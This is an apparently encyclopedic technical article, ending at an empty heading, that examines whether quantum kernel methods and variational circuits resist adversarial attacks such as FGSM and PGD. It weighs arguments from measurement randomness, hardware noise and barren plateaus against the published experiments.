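# Adversarial robustness of quantum kernel methods and variational circuits

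## Adversarial attacks, quantum classifiers and the argument for their robustness

Quantum kernel methods and variational circuits are machine-learning classifiers that run partly on a quantum computer. Both load ordinary data, such as the pixels of an image, into the state of a set of quantum bits and obtain a label from measurements on that state. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. Classical neural networks have little of it. Since about 2020, physicists and computer scientists have disagreed over whether quantum classifiers have more, and whether quantum mechanics would be the reason.

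Researchers are interested in the robustness of quantum classifiers partly because nobody has settled how much faster quantum computers can make machine learning. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) present robustness as a separate route to a quantum advantage, one that doesn't depend on speed or accuracy.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

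An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced one for GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising images. They shifted each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Random changes of the same size rarely do this. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, a review by West, Tsang and colleagues (2023), shows a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that stays accurate under random noise but fails under deliberate perturbations of equal strength. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model. Suppose a classifier adds up $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every value by only $\epsilon$ in the direction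 of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs, whereas random shifts mostly cancel.

The quantity $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, usually to any single input value:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon .$$

To spend the budget well the attacker needs a direction, and the gradient supplies it. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each input value and takes one full step uphill:

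$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one.

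Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the usual test with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. Their networks were all classical, and the loss of a quantum circuit may not have the same shape.

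FGSM and PGD in this form are white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients. A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on quantum models, describes a query-only attack that needs only the final label. The attack starts from a perturbation large enough to cause an error, tries random changes, and keeps those that shrink the perturbation while the label stays wrong.

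In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model and uses it against another. The attacker does not need access to the target model's internals. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) measured how often examples carry over between different machine-learning techniques and used transfer to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. An attacker can also combine queries with transfer by collecting a quantum model's answers, training a classical surrogate to reproduce them, and running PGD on the surrogate.

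### A classifier made of one qubit

A quantum bit, or qubit, has a state with two complex coefficients called amplitudes:

$$|\psi\rangle = a_0|0\rangle + a_1|1\rangle, \qquad |a_0|^2 + |a_1|^2 = 1 .$$

Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability $|a_0|^2$ and 1 with probability $|a_1|^2$. It also destroys the superposition, so the amplitudes are never output directly. A state of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes. According to the tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), classical computers can no longer record them all from around 100 qubits.

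A shot is one run of a circuit followed by one measurement. If outcome 0 counts as $+1$ and outcome 1 as $-1$, the average over infinitely many shots is the expectation value of the measurement, $|a_0|^2 - |a_1|^2$. Physicists write it as $\langle\psi|\sigma_z|\psi\rangle$. A classifier can use the sign of this number as its label.

Take a single input $x$ and let it rotate a qubit that starts in $|0\rangle$. The rotation $R_y(x) = \exp(-i x \sigma_y/2)$ produces the state $\cos(x/2)|0\rangle + \sin(x/2)|1\rangle$, and the expectation value is

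$$f(x) = \cos^2(x/2) - \sin^2(x/2) = \cos x .$$

The label is $+1$ for inputs between 0 and $\pi/2$ and $-1$ for inputs between $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. At $x = 1.2$ the output is $f = 0.362$, so the label is $+1$. The margin, the distance from the output to the value at which the label changes, is also 0.362.

Suppose $+1$ is correct and the loss is $L = -y f(x)$. The slope of $f$ at this point is $-\sin 1.2 = -0.932$, so the loss rises with $x$, and FGSM adds its whole budget. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the new input is 1.6, the output is $f(1.6) = -0.029$, and the label flips. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the output would be 0.071 and the label would not change. The threshold for flipping the label is a change of $\pi/2 - 1.2 = 0.371$. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches 1.6 in four steps and stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. PGD does no better than FGSM with one input, but its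 extra computation helps when many inputs interact and the gradient changes direction along the way.

The attacker can obtain the slope from the circuit itself. For a rotation gate of this kind the parameter-shift rule gives it exactly:

$$f'(x) = \tfrac12\Big(f(x + \tfrac{\pi}{2}) - f(x - \tfrac{\pi}{2})\Big).$$

At $x = 1.2$ the two outputs are $-0.932$ and $0.932$, and half their difference is $-0.932$. Razavi-Far and colleagues credit Lu, Duan and Deng with using the rule to extend FGSM to quantum models, which requires two circuit evaluations per gradient component.

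On real hardware, each of these numbers is an estimate. At $x = 1.2$, a single shot gives $+1$ with probability 0.681 and $-1$ otherwise. The standard error of the average over $S$ shots is $\sqrt{(1 - f^2)/S}$, or 0.093 for 100 shots.

### Three ways to encode data

The rule that turns classical data into a quantum state is the encoding. Angle encoding extends the one-qubit example by giving each of $N$ input values its own qubit and its own rotation:

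$$|\psi(x)\rangle = \bigotimes_{j=1}^{N} \Big(\cos\tfrac{x_j}{2}\,|0\rangle + \sin\tfrac{x_j}{2}\,|1\rangle\Big).$$

The circuit is shallow but wide. Dowling and colleagues write the rotation without the factor of one half, so the angle 1.2 above is 0.6 in their notation, and comparisons of budgets between papers have to account for this difference. They also have to account for how the data is scaled. Mapping pixel values between 0 and 1 onto angles between 0 and $\pi$ turns a pixel budget of 0.1 into a rotation of 0.314.

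Amplitude encoding uses the input values as the amplitudes, after dividing by the length of the vector so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$|\psi(x)\rangle = \frac{1}{\|x\|_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\,|j\rangle .$$

Since $n$ qubits have $2^n$ amplitudes, amplitude encoding fits the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into 10 qubits, whereas angle encoding needs 784. However, preparing an arbitrary state of this kind generally takes a circuit whose depth grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Dividing by the vector's length also discards overall brightness, so an image and a copy with every pixel value doubled give the same state.

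Re-upload encoding feeds the same data in repeatedly, with trainable gates $W_l(\theta_l)$ between the repetitions:

$$|\psi(x,\theta)\rangle = W_D(\theta_D)\,S(x)\cdots W_2(\theta_2)\,S(x)\,W_1(\theta_1)\,S(x)\,|0\rangle ,$$

where $S(x)$ is a block of data-dependent rotations and $D$ the number of repetitions. Pira and Rebentrost (2026), in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*, describe it as a refinement of angle encoding that holds the number of qubits fixed. The designer trades width for depth, which suits small and noisy machines.

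### Variational circuits and quantum kernels

A variational circuit is a quantum circuit with trainable gate angles. After the encoding it applies a transformation $U(\theta)$, and a measurement $Z$ on a few qubits gives

$$f_\theta(x) = \langle\psi(x)|\,U^\dagger(\theta)\,Z\,U(\theta)\,|\psi(x)\rangle ,$$

with the sign of $f_\theta$ as the label in a two-class problem. A classical computer adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the training data, much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network.

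A quantum kernel is a similarity score between two inputs. Hur (2026), in *When Quantum Meets AI*, defines it as the squared overlap of the two encoded states,

$$k(x, x') = |\langle\psi(x)|\psi(x')\rangle|^2 .$$

To estimate it, the quantum computer runs the encoding circuit for one input followed by the inverse of the encoding circuit for the other. If the inputs are equal, the second circuit undoes the first and every qubit returns to 0. In general the share of shots in which all qubits read 0 is an estimate of $k$. A classical algorithm, usually a support vector machine, then does the learning. Its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs $x_m$,

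$$f(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m\, k(x, x_m) + b ,$$

and again the sign gives the label.

The two models are closely related. Schuld and Killoran (2018), in *Quantum machine learning in feature Hilbert spaces*, treat the encoding as a feature map, a function that maps data into a much higher-dimensional space where a flat surface, or hyperplane, may separate the classes. A variational circuit searches for that hyperplane directly on the quantum device, while a kernel method finds it using similarities between data points. Havlíček, Córcoles and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised learning with quantum enhanced feature spaces*, proposed the same pair of classifiers.

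With one qubit, the two classifiers can compute exactly the same function. The angle-encoded kernel is $k(x, x') = \cos^2\big((x - x')/2\big)$. With two training inputs, one at 0 with weight $+1$ and one at $\pi$ with weight $-1$, and with $b = 0$, the kernel classifier outputs $\cos^2(x/2) - \sin^2(x/2) = \cos x$. This is the same function as before, so the same FGSM step changes the predicted class. The kernel value for the clean input 1.2 and the adversarial input 1.6 is 0.96, so the two states are nearly alike even though they fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

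In both models, if the encoding comes before the trained part, the output is linear in the density matrix $|\psi(x)\rangle\langle\psi(x)|$, the matrix form of the encoded state. Any curvature in the decision boundary, the set of points in the original input space where the label changes, therefore comes from the encoding. This no longer holds with re-upload encoding, which interleaves the two parts.

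### The argument for robustness

The case for quantum robustness rarely appears in one place. Assembled from the literature, it has five premises:

1. Measurement outcomes are random, so an attacker never learns the model's exact output.
2. The gradients of large quantum circuits vanish, so FGSM and PGD have nothing to follow.
3. The space of quantum states grows exponentially with the number of qubits.
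4. A classifier working in so large a space has a more complex decision boundary, and a more complex boundary is harder to exploit.
5. Quantum models learn features that classical models do not, so attacks computed on classical models miss them.

The premise about randomness has a precedent in classical machine learning, where engineers sometimes inject noise into a neural network to mask an attacker's perturbation. West and colleagues point out in their review that a quantum circuit has random output even on perfect hardware. They see this as an opportunity to derive robustness bounds, which is a more modest idea than hiding the model from an attacker. Pira and Rebentrost caution that superposition, entanglement and interference also make quantum systems highly sensitive to perturbations.

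Researchers mostly treat vanishing gradients as a problem for training. In a barren plateau, gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits, which can make a large circuit untrainable. The argument for robustness is that vanishing gradients also hinder the attacker. Razavi-Far and colleagues list a similar defence, in which randomised encoding circuits mask gradient information. But the trainer needs the gradient with respect to the gate angles $\theta$, while the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input $x$, and a proof that one is small does not by itself show that the other is small.

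Quantum classifiers work in an exponentially large state space. Schuld and Killoran valued its size because simple linear classifiers may become very powerful there, but they were not writing about security. The further claim that a large space produces a boundary that resists attack seems plausible because of classical work. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on models that behave too linearly and reported that some strongly nonlinear models are less vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues found that a robust boundary can be much more complicated than one that merely separates clean data. The claim depends on the converse, that complexity produces robustness, but a boundary can be complicated without being robust at all. A large state space may also push most states towards the boundary through a geometric effect called concentration of measure.

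Dowling and colleagues give the most developed argument that complexity protects a classifier. They argue that a chaotic circuit spreads any perturbation uncontrollably through the system, so an attacker cannot steer it precisely enough to change the label. This protection applies to universal attacks, which use a single perturbation to fool the model on every input, and the argument for it relies on a conjecture with numerical support. For strong attacks that alter only a few input values, the dependence reverses, and with angle encoding the guarantee covers circuits that spread information too little.

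The premise about features does not depend on the others. If a quantum classifier relies on different image properties than a classical network does, a perturbation tuned to the classical network may not fool the quantum classifier. West and colleagues observe that different features would suffice even if they did not improve accuracy.

### Three claims that go by one name

Researchers use "robust" in at least three senses when they describe quantum classifiers, and much of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from comparing claims that use different senses.

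One claim is that quantum classifiers resist white-box attacks, in that an attacker with full knowledge of the model fails to find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The published evidence is mostly against this. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) showed with concrete examples that quantum classifiers are vulnerable much as classical ones are. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) takes the same vulnerability as its starting point. Earlier proofs that robustness falls exponentially with the number of qubits concern states drawn at random from the whole space. In *Robust in Practice*, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020) found only a mild polynomial decline for encoded data drawn from a smooth distribution. This means that quantum classifiers are less fragile than some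 had feared, but not that they are more robust than classical ones.

Experiments can support white-box resistance only by showing that attacks fail, but an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. In gradient masking, this happens because the attacker's gradients are useless. Suppose the one-qubit classifier returned only its label. The label is constant around $x = 1.2$, so the gradient there is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The input 1.6 still gets the wrong label, and an attacker using only queries would find it after a few tries.

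The second claim concerns transferred attacks, which the attacker computes on a different model. These are a weaker test than white-box attacks. In a classical example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks in their tests and more than 64 per cent against transferred ones. The best-known experimental case for quantum robustness also relies on transferred attacks. West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) reported in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* that variational circuits largely resist attacks computed on classical networks, while white-box attacks on the same circuits succeed.

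Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the label. The one-qubit classifier has a simple certificate because the slope of $\cos x$ never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so moving $x$ by some amount changes $f$ by at most that amount. At $x = 1.2$, where the margin is 0.362, no change smaller than 0.362 can flip the label. The true limit is 0.371, so the certificate is slightly conservative. The successful step of 0.4 is outside the certified range.

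For larger models, Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, compute a lower bound of this sort from the distribution of measurement outcomes, so it can be used on real devices. Dowling and colleagues prove that weak perturbations cannot change the label if the output is far enough from zero. Franco, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, cover certificates based on noise and on the limits of telling two quantum states apart. Classical networks also have certificates, so having one does not establish a quantum advantage, although the size of the perturbation it guarantees against might.

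A certificate at a given budget rules out both white-box and transferred attacks at that budget, but a model that resists every transferred example can still fail against the first white-box attack. The premises of the robustness argument therefore differ in how much they could prove. Unfamiliar features can explain only resistance to transferred attacks. Vanishing gradients could stop FGSM and PGD, but they would not hinder query-only attacks and could not show that adversarial examples are absent. Randomness might obstruct an attacker who needs precise outputs, or it might be used in a proof as noise is in classical certificates. Only the premises about the state space and the decision boundary directly concern how far an input must move before its label changes.

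## Whether random measurement outcomes hide the model from an attacker

The first premise of the robustness argument is that an attacker sees only random measurement outcomes and so cannot learn the model's exact output or follow its gradient. A quantum classifier is random in three ways, which affect an attacker to different degrees.

Quantum mechanics fixes only the probability of each measurement outcome, so even someone who knows the whole circuit cannot tell what the next shot will give. An average over finitely many shots is also random, but its standard error, called shot noise, shrinks with the square root of the number of shots. Hardware noise comes from faulty gates and readout, and from decoherence, the loss of a quantum state to its surroundings. Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, point out that extra shots reduce shot noise but not hardware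 noise. Hardware noise changes the probabilities themselves, so extra shots only give a more precise estimate of the changed values.

The label depends on the expectation value, which is a fixed, smooth function of the input. For the one-qubit classifier this function is $\cos x$, and for larger circuits with angle encoding it is a sum of products of sines and cosines. Whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget therefore depends only on this function, and random outcomes can at most make the example harder to find. A label read from a single shot at $x = 1.2$ would be wrong 32 per cent of the time, so the classifier's owner has to average over many shots, and an attacker with access to the device can do the same.

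### Finding the slope from random outcomes

The parameter-shift rule, which gives the attacker an exact slope from two expectation values, works because the amplitudes of a rotated qubit contain $\cos(x/2)$ and $\sin(x/2)$, and probabilities are quadratic in the amplitudes. As a function of one rotation angle, the output of any circuit must therefore have the form

$$f(x) = A + B\cos x + C\sin x ,$$

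where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the rest of the circuit. Half the difference between the outputs at $x+\pi/2$ and $x-\pi/2$ is then $-B\sin x + C\cos x$, which is the derivative of $f$. If an input value appears in several gates, as it does with re-upload encoding, the attacker applies the rule to each gate and adds the results.

In practice the attacker has to estimate both expectation values from shots. At $x = 1.2$ they are $-0.932$ and $0.932$, and with 10 shots each the standard error of the slope is

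$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1-0.932^2}{10} + \frac{1-0.932^2}{10}} \approx 0.08 .$$

The slope is $-0.932$, more than eleven standard errors from zero, and FGSM uses only its sign. The attacker would get the wrong sign only if the unlikely outcome, which has probability 0.034, appeared in at least 11 of the 20 shots, and the chance of that is about one in $10^{11}$. If the owner used the same 20 shots to estimate the label, a majority vote would be wrong almost 3 per cent of the time and tied another 4 per cent. In this example, the attacker learns which direction to perturb the input more reliably than the owner learns the label.

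An attacker who instead compared the outputs at 1.19 and 1.21, again with 10 shots each, would have to detect a difference of 0.019 with a standard error of 0.42. The slope estimate would then have a standard error of about 21. The parameter-shift rule avoids this problem because its shift is large, so the two outputs it compares are far apart.

### Averaging over randomness

Some classical defences add fresh noise to each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker's answer is to compute gradients for many draws $r$ and average them, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

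$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x,r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(x,r)\big] .$$

The error of this average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. With enough draws, the attacker is left with the gradient of the classifier's typical behaviour, which the owner cannot randomise away without losing accuracy. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, note that attacks adapted to such a defence beat it with negligible extra effort. Randomness has worked better in classical robustness certificates, where the noise is part of a proof and need not stay secret.

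The same averaging works against a quantum classifier, but it takes more computation. When attacking a classical network, backpropagation gives the whole input gradient with about as much computation as five ordinary runs of the network, however many inputs there are. The parameter-shift rule needs a separate pair of shifted circuits, with their own shots, for every input value.

Li and colleagues worked out how this cost grows with the number of input values $d$. They measured the perturbation budget as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and they assumed that the attacker spends $s$ shots on each input value. Every component of the estimated gradient then has a variance of $\sigma^2/s$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance per shot. These errors turn the estimate away from the true gradient $g$ by an angle $\alpha$, with

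$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\alpha] \approx 1 - \frac{(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{2s\,\|g\|^2} .$$

Each additional input adds an independent error, so $s$ must grow with $d$ to keep the angle small. For a fixed perturbation budget and a gradient of constant length, the total number of shots grows as $d^2$. If the budget instead grows as $\sqrt d$, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant, and the attacker accepts a fixed shortfall in the loss, the total grows as $d^{5/2}$.

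In simulations with 4 to 10 qubits and 16 to 784 inputs, the total number of shots grew faster, as $d^{3.00}$ on MNIST and $d^{3.07}$ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, because the gradients shrank as the circuits grew. At 784 inputs, a single FGSM example took about $5 \times 10^8$ shots. At 100 microseconds per shot, one example would take 15 hours on one device, and attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images would take 17 years.

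A white-box attacker can simulate a 10-qubit circuit on an ordinary computer and use backpropagation, because the circuit's state has only 1,024 amplitudes, so these figures do not describe a working defence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the work of estimating gradients is a barrier only for circuits that classical computers cannot simulate, and they had to extrapolate to that regime. They also leave open whether biased gradient estimates, which need fewer circuits, would lower the exponent. The bound does not apply to transfer attacks or to query-only attacks that search without gradients, because neither estimates the quantum model's gradient. Query-only attacks that estimate it from the model's answers still take more work as the number of inputs grows. Work that grows as the cube of the input size is a much weaker obstacle than the exponential growth on which cryptography relies.

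An attacker may also succeed without an accurate gradient. Li and colleagues tested a five-step iterative attack on models with 16, 25, 64 and 121 inputs. In three of the four models, the attack was up to 0.9 percentage points stronger with moderate shot noise than with exact gradients. They attribute this to the noise moving the search out of shallow minima.

On ibm_boston, a 156-qubit IBM processor, they attacked a four-qubit classifier of digits shrunk to 12 pixels. With two shots per pixel, or 24 in total, the attack reduced accuracy to 42.2 per cent. With 2,048 shots per pixel, it reduced accuracy to 14.0 per cent, and an exact gradient would have reduced it to 10 per cent. Part of the drop at two shots came from the large perturbation budget, which sometimes let a nearly random direction cross the decision boundary. Hardware noise did little to protect the gradient. At 2,048 shots per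 pixel, the median cosine of the angle between the measured and exact gradients was 0.98.

### Depolarising noise as a defence

A different proposal is to let hardware noise protect the classifier, or to add noise on purpose. The simplest model is depolarising noise, which replaces the quantum state with a completely random one with probability $p$. In a classifier with $K$ classes, where $y_k(\sigma)$ is the probability of class $k$ for an encoded state $\sigma$, the noise changes the probabilities to

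$$\tilde y_k(\sigma) = \frac{p}{K} + (1-p)\,y_k(\sigma) .$$

*Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) used this formula to derive a certificate through differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if a small change in its input changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. The idea comes from database security, where it prevents an observer from telling whether one person's record is present.

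To see how the noise supplies such a factor, suppose an attacker replaces $\sigma$ with a state $\rho$ at trace distance $\tau$. The trace distance is the largest difference between two states that any measurement can register in the probability of an outcome. The noise shrinks this difference to at most $(1-p)\tau$. It also gives every class a probability of at least $p/K$. The ratio between the probabilities before and after the attack therefore cannot exceed

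$$r = 1 + \frac{K(1-p)\,\tau}{p} .$$

In the worst case, the attack divides the probability of the correct class by $r$ and multiplies that of the next most probable class by $r$, so it can't change the label if the correct class is initially more than $r^2$ times as probable as any other. Since $r$ falls as $p$ rises, Du and colleagues concluded that more noise makes the model more robust. They also saw a possible quantum advantage in the bound, because it depends on the number of classes but not on other details of the model.

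The bound is much weaker for quantum kernel classifiers. Their measurement checks for one of the $D = 2^n$ possible outcomes on $n$ qubits, and the noise ensures only that this outcome has probability at least $p/D$. $K$ in the formula therefore becomes $D$, and the certified distance shrinks as qubits are added.

Depolarising noise does not move the decision boundary, which is a problem for the argument. The noise changes all the class probabilities by the same rule, so the most probable class stays the most probable. Du and colleagues prove this to show that the noise does not harm the classifier, but it also means that every adversarial example keeps its wrong label.

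The simplest example is a two-class model that uses the sign of an expectation value. If the observable is traceless, as $\sigma_z$ is, its average over a completely random state is zero, so the noise multiplies the expectation value by $1-p$. With $p = 0.5$, the one-qubit classifier's output changes from 0.362 to 0.181 at $x = 1.2$ and from $-0.029$ to $-0.015$ at $x = 1.6$. The label still flips at $\pi/2$, and FGSM takes the same step because the slope has halved but kept its sign.

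Du and colleagues show that, under noise, the owner needs about $1/(1-p)^2$ times as many shots to recover the same label with the same confidence. At $x = 1.2$, matching the reliability of 100 noiseless shots takes about 445 shots when $p = 0.5$. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Razavi-Far and colleagues, gives typical qubit error rates between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$. If each of 320 two-qubit gates added depolarising noise of strength 0.01, only 4 per cent of the signal would survive and the owner would need more than 600 times as many shots. The attacker's slope shrinks by the same factor as the signal, so noise increases the number of shots needed both to attack the model and to use it.

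The certificate still grows with $p$, but this is misleading, because for two classes it approaches the limit that holds without noise and never exceeds it. In a numerical example, Du and colleagues trained a small variational circuit on Iris, a set of flower measurements, and attacked one test flower for which the noiseless circuit gave the correct class a probability of 58.92 per cent. For this flower, their bound certifies a trace distance of 0.010 at $p = 0.1$, 0.047 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.081 at $p = 0.9$. Without noise, no perturbation with a trace distance below 0.089 can bring the probability below one half, because the trace distance limits the change in any probability.

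The simulated attacks are consistent with this. At $p = 0.5$, an attack with a distance of 0.02 left the label unchanged, while one with a distance of 0.2 changed the label by reducing the probability of the correct class to 49.42 per cent. Undoing the rescaling gives 48.84 per cent for the noiseless circuit on the same attacked input, so the label would have changed without noise too.

Real devices have other kinds of noise, some of which move the boundary. A qubit that relaxes to 0 with probability $\gamma$ turns the output $f$ into $(1-\gamma)f + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the boundary of the one-qubit classifier moves from 1.571 to 1.682. This puts it 0.111 farther from inputs labelled $+1$ and closer to inputs on the other side by the same amount.

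Another candidate is to add random rotations to the classifier. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022) do this in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, show that the result is differentially private, and derive a certified bound from this. They support the bound with simulations that use noise from a seven-qubit IBM device. In the one-qubit classifier, adding a normally distributed random angle with standard deviation $s_r$ would only multiply the average output by $e^{-s_r^2/2}$, again without moving the boundary. In a circuit with re-upload encoding, the output can also contain faster oscillations such as $\cos 3x$, which random rotations damp more strongly. The noise could then smooth a complicated boundary and so move it further from some inputs, much as deliberate noise does in classical certificates.

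### Tests of noisy classifiers

Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, tested whether depolarising noise helps against white-box attacks. They simulated variational circuits with amplitude encoding at several noise strengths and attacked them with FGSM or PGD. The seven tasks included Iris, two medical datasets, and MNIST with two, four and ten digits. On Iris and the medical data, noise raised accuracy under strong attacks, but mostly where accuracy had already fallen to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes. On MNIST, noise gave no significant benefit for two digits and none for four or ten.

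Their results for CIFAR2, a two-class task made from CIFAR-10 photographs, show how noise can look like robustness:

| | No noise | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 82.5% | 79.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 56.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

With $p = 0.1$, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose by two percentage points, or four of the 200 test images. This gain is well within chance, and accuracy on clean images fell by more. At $p = 0.5$, the attack had no effect on accuracy because accuracy was already too low to be useful.

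The collapse at $p = 0.5$ shows that the noise in these circuits did more than rescale the output. Winderl and colleagues define $p$ differently from Du and colleagues. Winderl's channel multiplies a single-qubit signal by $1 - 4p/3$, which erases it at $p = 0.75$ and reverses its sign at $p = 0.9$. Noise that acts on individual qubits also damps some parts of the output more than others. As a result, the average certified distance on two-digit MNIST fell from 0.024 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.0015 at $p = 0.5$, although the formula was supposed to give larger distances for more noise. Adding noise also did not help circuits that had already been adversarially trained, that is, trained on data that included attacked examples.

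The strongest experimental claim that hardware noise improves robustness comes from *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran variational circuits on 20 superconducting qubits and reported a robustness score more than 64 times that of a classical network of comparable size and accuracy. They attribute the difference to noise that weakens the gradients. However, the score measures how steeply the output responds to an attack, as the average of $1/(1+e^S)$ over the test inputs, where $S$ is the change in the log-odds of the label per unit of perturbation. Noise can improve this score without moving any input further from the decision boundary. For the one-qubit classifier and the step from 1.2 to 1.6, depolarising noise of strength 0.5 raises the score 26-fold, from 0.0016 to 0.043, but the attack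 still succeeds. This calculation uses the size of the change as $S$ and measures the perturbation as a fraction of the input range from 0 to $\pi$.

The same experiment provides evidence that attacks can succeed despite hardware noise. Its FGSM variant changes only selected input values with large gradients, so it needs fewer measurements and is less affected by noisy ones. On ten inputs from each of two datasets, the attacks flipped the label at an average distance within about 0.003 of the theoretical minimum. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance on the single output qubit, and the full 20-qubit states may have been further apart, so the attack may have been further from optimal than it appears. It still changed the labels on a real, noisy processor. A review by West and colleagues describes an earlier hardware experiment by Ren and colleagues, in which the accuracy of a classifier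 of quantum states fell from 100 per cent on clean inputs to 25 per cent on adversarial ones.

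## Whether vanishing gradients stop gradient-based attacks

The second premise of the robustness argument is that large quantum circuits have gradients too small for an attacker to follow. It relies on the barren plateau, a well-documented obstacle to training. A circuit has a barren plateau if, over random choices of its gate angles, the variance of a gradient component falls exponentially with the number of qubits $n$:

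$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\partial_k f_\theta] \in \mathcal O(b^{-n}), \qquad b > 1 .$$

The average gradient is zero, so a tiny variance means almost every gradient is tiny. The definition in *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) also covers circuits whose outputs, rather than gradients, are almost always close to their average.

*Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean et al., 2018) traced vanishing gradients to randomness in the circuit. A 2-design is a collection of circuits whose averages and variances match those of completely random circuits. If the part of the circuit before or after a gate forms a 2-design, the gradient for that gate is exponentially small with high probability. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca et al., 2023) gives the intuition. The output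 is the overlap between the encoded state and the measurement operator carried back through the circuit. Both belong to an exponentially large space, where two unrelated objects barely overlap.

### From gate angles to input values

These results concern the trainable angles $\theta$ and not the input $x$. An encoding gate is also a rotation, however, so the same averaging applies to it if the circuit that follows is random enough. Suppose each of $n$ input values rotates its own qubit, the trained part comes from a 2-design, and the label is the sign of one qubit's expectation value. Averaging over the 2-design gives the typical size (the standard deviation) of the output and of its slope:

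$$\operatorname{sd}[f] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2^n+1}}, \qquad \operatorname{sd}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot 2^n}} .$$

So barren plateaus can affect an attacker, but three features of real classifiers limit how often they do.

The review *Recent advances for quantum classifiers* (2021) stresses that barren plateaus depend on the circuit's depth and on the loss function, and cites a proof that quantum convolutional networks do not have them. In a shallow circuit with gates between neighbouring qubits, a measurement on one qubit depends on at most $2L$ qubits after $L$ layers. Inputs on the remaining qubits have a gradient of exactly zero, but the attacker loses nothing, because changing those inputs has no effect on the label.

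The encoding also matters, because amplitude encoding uses so few qubits that a decline exponential in the number of qubits is only polynomial in the number of pixels. An MNIST image fits in 10 qubits, where the typical output on a plateau would be 0.03, which a few thousand shots can distinguish from zero.

Training matters most, because a barren plateau describes an average over random angles, whereas an attacker faces the trained angles. Dowling and colleagues show that a model trained to a low enough loss on enough examples also has outputs well away from zero, on average, on new data from the same distribution. Such a model must have substantial slopes somewhere. If its output is 0.6 for one image and $-0.6$ for another, it changes by 1.2 along any path between them. When the inputs are angles between 0 and $\pi$, the absolute slopes must add up to at least $1.2/\pi = 0.38$ at some point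 on the straight line between the images. With 30 inputs, this is an average of 0.013 per input, about 590 times the typical slope on a 30-qubit plateau. The slope could still be small at the image itself, and then PGD from several random starting points would work better than a single FGSM step.

### The owner needs the shots too

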